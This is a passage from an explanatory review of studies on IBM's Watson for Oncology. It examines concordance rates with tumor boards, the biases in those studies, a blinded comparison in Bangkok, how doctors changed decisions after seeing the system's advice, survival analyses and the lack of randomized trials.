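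That may be right, but the comparison is weak. Two Manipal studies included 1,258 of the 1,528 patients in the board group, and one Chinese study included 1,997 of the 2,899 in the other group, so the gap could reflect differences between those hospitals. Without the Manipal studies, agreement with boards falls to about 83%, based on only 270 patients. The review's 78.5% average for China is also inflated, because it gives a study of 31 patients the same weight as the study of 1,997. Weighted by patients, the average is about 58%.

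Reviews sometimes report different results for the same patients. For one group of 120 Chinese breast cancer patients, Draulis and colleagues list 82% agreement, while *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* lists 64%.

### Reasons that the studies documented

Lee's study has the clearest evidence on how insurance affected agreement. After South Korea began to reimburse biologic drugs for colorectal cancer, doctors started to use them widely, but the system kept putting older chemotherapy first. As a result, agreement for metastatic disease fell from 64% to 20%, according to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*.

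In a Chinese study of 302 breast cancer patients, a tumor board agreed with Watson for Oncology in 77% of early cases but only 27.5% of metastatic ones. About 40% of the metastatic disagreements arose because the system recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of targeted drugs that China had not yet approved. In another 43%, the system recommended a single chemotherapy drug where the board wanted a combination.

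Choi and colleagues gave a reason for each of the 38 stomach cancer cases in which the board's choice was not green:

- In 19 cases, the patient had had surgery and the board chose the drug S-1 alone, while the system recommended other drugs or chemotherapy with radiation.
- In 11 cases, the patient had metastatic cancer with the protein HER2, and the board chose a different drug combination.
- In three cases, the patient wanted to join a clinical trial.
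- In three cases, the patient refused a biologic drug that insurance did not cover.
- In two cases, the system had not taken account of the patient's medical history.

Cost may have mattered in more than three cases. Elsewhere in the paper, Choi and colleagues say that South Korean insurance did not cover the combinations the system recommended for HER2-positive metastatic cancer.

Local practice explains much of the disagreement in two Chinese studies. In Changsha, 34 of the 51 disagreements arose because the doctors gave chemotherapy and radiation one after the other, while the system recommended giving them together. The doctors believed their patients often could not tolerate both at once. In seven more cases they used Chinese drugs that the system did not offer. They calculated that agreement would have risen from 66% to 93% if the system had accepted these local treatments. In Qingdao,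 the patient received SOX, a combination of S-1 and oxaliplatin that the system did not list, in 55 of the 107 disagreements. Accepting it would have raised agreement from 54% to 78%. Both projections assume that the system would have rated the local treatment acceptable for all of these patients.

Differences between countries cannot explain all the disagreements, because the system also departed from the American NCCN guidelines. In a study of nearly 2,000 Chinese breast cancer patients, doctors attributed a third of the disagreements to advice that did not match those guidelines and only 11% to treatments that were unavailable in China. In Incheon, Kim and colleagues found that the South Korean board's choices followed the NCCN guidelines in 97% of cases. The system's choices followed them in 88% of cases according to the paper's text, or 93% according to its table. The Ruijin doctors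 gave some patients with metastatic rectal cancer the drug cetuximab, as the NCCN guidelines advised, but the system did not offer it. The doctors suspected that MSK treated such patients differently.

### Patterns with less certain causes

Several studies found that agreement varied with cancer stage, but the reasons are mostly inferred. At Manipal, the board's original decisions matched the system's advice in 79% of cases without metastases and 46% of cases with metastases. Somashekhar told The Hospitalist that agreement is easier to reach when a type of tumor has few treatment options. The Nanjing results fit this idea, with 89% agreement for triple-negative tumors, which lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target, and 55% for one of the hormone-sensitive types. In their final paper, however, Somashekhar and colleagues found no effect of receptor status on agreement.

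Agreement on lung cancer in Changsha followed the opposite pattern, at 42% in stage III and 89% in stage IV. This is probably because doctors often combine chemotherapy with radiation in stage III, so the dispute over timing arose mainly there. For stomach cancer, Choi and colleagues write that agreement was more likely in stage IV or recurrent disease, but their own counts show the reverse. Watson rated the board's choice green for 6 of the 25 patients with stage IV or recurrent disease and for 21 of the other 40.

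Agreement was often lower for older patients. In Nanjing, among patients who had chemotherapy after surgery, it fell from 70% at age 40 or younger to 44% above 70. Coiera suggested that doctors may spare older patients with other illnesses from aggressive treatment, and that the system may not allow for this. This happened at Ruijin, where the system recommended standard drug treatment for patients over 80 whom the doctors would not have given chemotherapy. In Incheon, the system was more cautious than the doctors and did not recommend oxaliplatin for patients over 70.

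Differences between software versions may explain some of these contradictions. Incheon used version 16.9, Changsha 17.1, Ruijin 17.3 to 17.11 and Qingdao 18.3. At Ruijin, agreement rose in most treatment groups as updates arrived, but in three groups it fell again among the last 50 patients. None of these hospitals reported running the same patients through two versions, so the effect of an update is hard to separate from a change in the patients. For stomach cancer, agreement was 88% in Incheon with version 16.9 but only 54% in Qingdao with the newer version 18.3, perhaps because many patients in Qingdao received SOX, or because the board in Incheon had seen the system's advice.

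## What agreement could not show, and what other tests found

Concordance does not show whether a treatment was a good one. Each patient falls into one of four situations:

| Situation | What the study records | Effect of following the system |
|---|---|---|
| Same treatment, and it is a good choice | Agreement | None |
| Same treatment, and it is a poor choice | Agreement | None, but doctors feel surer of a mistake |
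| Different treatments, and the system's is better | Disagreement | The patient gains |
| Different treatments, and the doctors' is better | Disagreement | The patient loses |

Suppose doctors and the system agree on treatment for 80 of 100 patients. Following the system for the other 20 would help them if its treatments are better and harm them if the doctors' are better, but concordance is 80% in both cases.

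In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela point out that a system can only be better than doctors if it sometimes disagrees with them, so a hospital that wants better treatment should not hope for perfect agreement. They think high agreement supports buying the system for a different reason, to save specialists' time. IBM also argued that because Watson agreed with physicians in most cases, "experts can focus on what they do best". However, doctors save less time if they still check every recommendation.

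To tell the four situations apart, researchers need a standard independent of the doctors and the system. They can often find one in diagnosis, because a later test shows who was right. But each patient receives only one treatment, and nobody sees how the other would have worked. Randomized trials come closest to a standard, but they leave many treatment decisions unsettled. Researchers with ties to IBM conceded in a 2019 paper on Chinese breast cancer patients, quoted by The Hospitalist, that disagreement "does not imply that one treatment is correct" and the other is not.

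Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. The Copenhagen hospital turned the system down after the doctors there agreed with its recommendations in about a third of cases. That was sensible for specialists who trusted their own guidelines, but the disagreement did not prove the system wrong.

### The dispute over trials

In a presentation dated June 26, 2017, Andrew Norden, then still at IBM, told colleagues that the design of these studies made "negative findings unlikely", STAT reported. The published passages do not explain the remark, but several features of the studies fit it. Hospitals left out cases that the system did not support, most counted orange options as agreement, and Manipal's board reconsidered only the cases where it had disagreed with the system.

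Norden expected sophisticated customers to ask for prospective studies, which follow patients from the decision onward, to see whether the system improved compliance with guidelines, lowered costs or raised the quality of care. Norden thought the system "as currently designed" was unlikely to do any of these, and warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" and seriously damage the business.

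Regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require a clinical trial before IBM sold the system. Pilar Ossorio, the bioethicist who had warned about bias in the training, thought they should have. In the STAT investigation that Scientific American reprinted, Ossorio said a company should have to prove such a product safe and effective before using it on patients. Norden, who had by then left IBM, disagreed, saying that doctors accept many practices that no randomized trial supports and that nobody had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers.

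The comparison with parachutes is weak. Nobody needs a trial of parachutes because nearly everyone who jumps without one dies. A cancer patient without Watson for Oncology still had a doctor, and often a whole tumor board, so the system's effect was likely to be modest and could easily have been negative, which is when a trial is most useful. Norden's public confidence is also hard to reconcile with the June presentation. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and author on medical AI, attributed the lack of a trial to the fact that hospitals were already buying the system, so a trial could do little for sales and a poor result would be very bad news for IBM.

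Some prospective customers wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking" and were not interested in agreement, Vincent The of MRDM told STAT in 2018. MRDM, a Dutch company, was working with IBM to introduce the system in the Netherlands.

### A blinded comparison in Bangkok

At Bumrungrad, Suwanvecho and colleagues asked oncologists to judge treatments without knowing whether they came from the hospital's doctors or from the system. IBM Watson Health funded the study, which covered patients the hospital had treated for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer between January 2017 and July 2018. The researchers paired each patient's actual treatment with one that the system marked green, using only options available in Thailand. The system sometimes gave several green options, so fewer than 280 patients produced 313 pairs.

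In 166 pairs the two treatments were identical, and the researchers counted these as acceptable without further review. They hid the source of the treatments in the other 147 pairs, shuffled them and gave them to a panel of experienced oncologists from the hospital, who reached these verdicts in 2019:

| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both treatments acceptable | 53 |
| Only the hospital's treatment acceptable | 47 |
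| Only the system's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither treatment acceptable | 28 |

The system's treatment was therefore unacceptable in 47 + 28 = 75 pairs, or 24% of the 313. The hospital's treatment was unacceptable in 19 + 28 = 47 pairs, or 15%. Of the 147 pairs the panel reviewed, the system's treatment was unacceptable in 51% and the hospital's in 32%. The panel might also have rejected some of the identical treatments if it had reviewed them. For one patient with rectal cancer, for example, it found both options out of date, and the doctors and the system could also have agreed on an outdated treatment for other patients.

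Most of the gap came from lung and colon cancer. In the 88 lung cancer pairs, the system's treatment was unacceptable in 24 and the hospital's in 9. In the 70 colon cancer pairs, the counts were 11 and 3. In the 126 breast cancer pairs, they were nearly equal, at 36 for the system and 33 for the hospital.

"Acceptable" meant compliant with Bumrungrad's own practices, so the test still partly measured agreement, with a panel instead of the treating doctor. If MSK had good reason to prefer a treatment that Bumrungrad did not use, the panel would have rejected it. The panel members may also have recognized their colleagues' habits even with the labels hidden. Both factors favored the hospital, although the test also helped Watson by leaving out drugs that were unavailable in Thailand.

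Even so, this study is more informative than a concordance rate because it sorts the disagreements. In more than a third of them, both treatments were acceptable, so the disagreement did not matter much. In 19 pairs, the system's treatment was better by the panel's standard. In one of these, the hospital had given a 70-year-old with advanced lung cancer only radiation to relieve symptoms. The panel thought the patient should have had chemotherapy, which the system recommended.

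A doctor who always switched to the system's treatment would have replaced an unacceptable choice with an acceptable one in 19 pairs and done the reverse in 47. By the panel's standard, the advice could improve treatment only if doctors could tell when to ignore it. In one of the 47 pairs, the system added bevacizumab to a lung cancer patient's chemotherapy, and the panel objected to the risk of bleeding and the cost. The system had recommended the same drug for a bleeding patient in Norden's slides.

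### What doctors did after seeing the advice

In New Jersey, McNamara and colleagues tested how the advice affected doctors. They showed breast cancer cases to three breast specialists and to ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers, including six who mainly treated blood cancers. Each doctor chose a treatment, saw the system's options and chose again.

In 339 such decisions, the non-specialists chose a green or orange treatment 75.5% of the time before seeing the advice and 95.3% afterwards. Their red choices fell from 83 to 16. The breast specialists' rate of green or orange choices changed little, from 89.7% to 88.5% in 78 decisions.

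These figures show that the advice influenced non-specialists, but not that it improved their decisions, because each choice was scored by the color the system had given it. If the system was wrong about a treatment, a doctor who changed a decision to match its advice would still have counted as improving. The non-specialists agreed with the system more often than the breast specialists did, so some of them may have followed it where a specialist would have refused. In seven of the 88 cases, at least two of the three specialists had rejected the system's advice. One of these patients was an 85-year-old woman with cancer in at least five lymph nodes, for whom the system proposed hormone treatment and all three specialists chose chemotherapy. McNamara and colleagues do not report what the non-specialists did in these cases.

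Non-specialists changed about 133 of their 339 decisions. The system had marked only 83 of their original choices red, so at least 50 of the changes replaced a treatment it had rated acceptable. This suggests that the doctors often deferred to the system's ranking even when it had not flagged their original choice.

The study also had no comparison group of doctors who simply looked at the cases a second time. Besides the system's advice, the screen showed data from Cota, the company Norden had joined, on how doctors had treated similar patients and how many of those patients were alive after one and three years. Some of the effect may have come from those data. The authors included Norden and employees of IBM and Cota.

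One of the three breast specialists had left MSK five years earlier. This doctor chose the system's green option in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for the other two. One would expect such a difference if the system had learned MSK's habits, but the evidence is weak. The P value was 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, and one doctor may differ from two colleagues for many reasons.

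A larger Chinese study found that the system influenced doctors much less. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an artificial intelligence clinical decision support system on treatment decisions*, had ten oncologists choose treatments for 1,977 patients before and after seeing the system's options. The oncologists changed 105 decisions, or 5%. In a review of such studies, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023) report that doctors replaced the original treatment in 69% of these changes and, in the rest, kept it and added the system's option as an equal alternative.

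Xu and colleagues also checked the decisions against the NCCN guidelines, a measure that did not come from the system's colors, and found that adherence rose by 0.5%. Suwanvecho and colleagues say that adherence in the same study rose from 89% to 97%. The two figures are compatible if the larger rise applies only to the 105 changed decisions, since eight percentage points of 105 is about eight patients, or 0.4% of the total. The gain is real but very small, and the system had guidelines among its inputs.

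At Manipal, the tumor board changed 13.6% of its decisions after seeing the system's advice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *IBM Watson Health touts recent studies*. The prospective study covered 1,000 cases and was presented at a conference in 2019. According to IBM's description in a collection published by COCIR, a European trade association for medical technology, the board first made its decision, then looked at the recommendations and supporting articles, and gave its reasons for any change. The study did not record what happened to the patients.

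The smallest effect came from Guy's Cancer Centre in London. Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system*, gave 213 earlier breast cancer cases to two teams, each made up of an oncologist and a surgeon.

| Doctors | Decisions | Changed after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, breast specialists | 78 | 6% |
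| New Jersey, other oncologists | 339 | 39% |
| China, ten oncologists | 1,977 | 5% |
| Manipal, tumor board | 1,000 | 13.6% |
| Guy's, first team | 213 | One case |
| Guy's, second team | 213 | Three cases |

Martin and colleagues concluded that the system offered these teams "minimal clinical benefit" as a support tool, but they saw more promise in using it to save time. After they counted four known differences between American and British practice as agreement, the system matched a local panel's overall treatment plan in 92% of cases. They then developed simple rules, based on facts such as cancer stage and age, to identify cases in which the system always matched the panel. About 40% of cases qualified and could, in their view, skip the full tumor board.

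Agreement is a suitable measure here because the aim is to reproduce the board's decision with less work. But the test was easy to pass, because only 16 cases remained in which the system and the panel disagreed about the plan, and the researchers tested their rules on the same patients they had used to build them. The rules would probably miss some such cases among new patients. Several of the researchers had worked for IBM, which helped pay for data entry.

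### Survival

Two Chinese hospitals compared how long patients lived. In Qingdao, Tian and colleagues divided their 235 stomach cancer patients by whether the system rated their treatment green or orange. Average survival was 30.0 months for patients whose treatment had one of those ratings and 16.4 months for the rest. Tian and colleagues took this as support for the system's advice.

Doctors entered the cases after the patients had been treated, so the system had not advised on any of these treatments. The study could show only that patients who received certain treatments lived longer. The groups also differed from the start, as 21% of patients in the group with agreement had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% in the other. Patients with early cancer live longer, and their treatment is often less disputed.

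After adjusting for stage, HER2 status and how abnormal the tumor cells looked, Tian and colleagues found that patients in the agreement group died at 0.374 times the rate of the others. (The abstract gives 0.312, the figure before adjustment.) This large difference need not have come from the choice of treatment. Six patients in the disagreement group received apatinib, which the paper describes as a third-line treatment for metastatic disease. Doctors usually give third-line drugs to patients for whom other drugs have failed, and those patients have a poor outlook whatever the system recommends.

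The main reason for disagreement also makes it hard to credit the system with the difference in survival. About half of the disagreement group received SOX, the drug combination missing from the system's list. Tian and colleagues defend SOX as safe and effective and wanted IBM to add it. If they are right, treatment with SOX cannot explain why patients in this group died sooner.

*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern among 175 patients in Wenzhou. Patients whose treatment the system did not accept died at 2.8 times the rate of the rest (plausible range about 1.3 to 6). Agreement fell from 87.5% in stage I to 47.1% in stage IV, so the sickest patients were again concentrated in the disagreement group. Mao and colleagues followed patients for at most three years and called for a large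 randomized trial.

Such a trial could assign some patients to doctors who used the system and others to doctors who did not, then compare survival, side effects and quality of life. In 2017 IBM executives said they were pursuing studies of the system's effect on doctors and patients but had completed none. Oehring and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2022 and included 31 studies of cancer decision-support systems, 23 of them on Watson for Oncology. Only three of the 31 were prospective, and all three tested other systems. The review looked for studies of agreement, so it could have missed a trial of patient outcomes. But in 2023, after IBM had shelved the product, Martin and colleagues were still asking for prospective studies of clinical effectiveness.

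### Hospitals without oncologists

The case for the system was strongest in places without specialists. UB Songdo Hospital in the Mongolian capital had no oncologists, and its doctors followed the system's suggestions almost 100% of the time. The hospital's majority owner was the company of Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at Bumrungrad. Chen told Ross and Swetlitz that patients who would otherwise have seen generalists with little cancer training were now getting top-level expertise.

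Chen may well have been right that patients benefited. The proper comparison is with what the Mongolian generalists would have prescribed on their own, and advice that a Bangkok panel found unacceptable in a quarter of pairs could still have been better than that. The New Jersey results also suggest this, since the doctors who knew less about breast cancer changed their minds most. But those doctors were all oncologists, and no published study appears to have measured what the Mongolian generalists would have chosen without the system or how their patients fared.

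The danger was also greatest at hospitals without cancer specialists. Specialists at Bumrungrad could reject a drug that might cause bleeding, but a generalist who follows nearly every suggestion will follow most of the mistaken ones too. Di Nucci and colleagues ask how a hospital without cancer specialists could assess the system at all. Measuring concordance with its own doctors would not help, because the hospital buys the system to improve on their judgment. They also suggest that a poorer country might do better in the long run to spend the money on training doctors. A study of patient outcomes mattered most for hospitals without specialists, and IBM could have compared those that adopted the system early with similar ones still waiting for it.

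### Tests of language models

Researchers now put similar questions to language models. An early pilot, *Evaluating ChatGPT as an adjunct for the multidisciplinary tumor board decision-making* (Lukac, Dayan and colleagues, 2023), measured ChatGPT's agreement with a German tumor board on ten breast cancer cases. It had the same weakness as the Watson studies and was much smaller. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, July 2026) compared a medically specialized AI system with a general-purpose one in a blinded study across several centers. Blinding guards against judges who favor one source, but a benchmark like this does not measure patient outcomes. *Integrating Large Language Models with Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Treatment* (2026) describes a system that combines clinical data with cancer stages extracted from pathology reports.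 Its developers say it can help less experienced clinicians, the same group IBM hoped to reach, but they leave testing on data from several hospitals to future work. A more useful measure is whether software improves tumor boards' decisions. The review *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* (2025) reports that when boards changed a decision after using an older kind of software that applies written guidelines, the new decision was better in 75% of cases.
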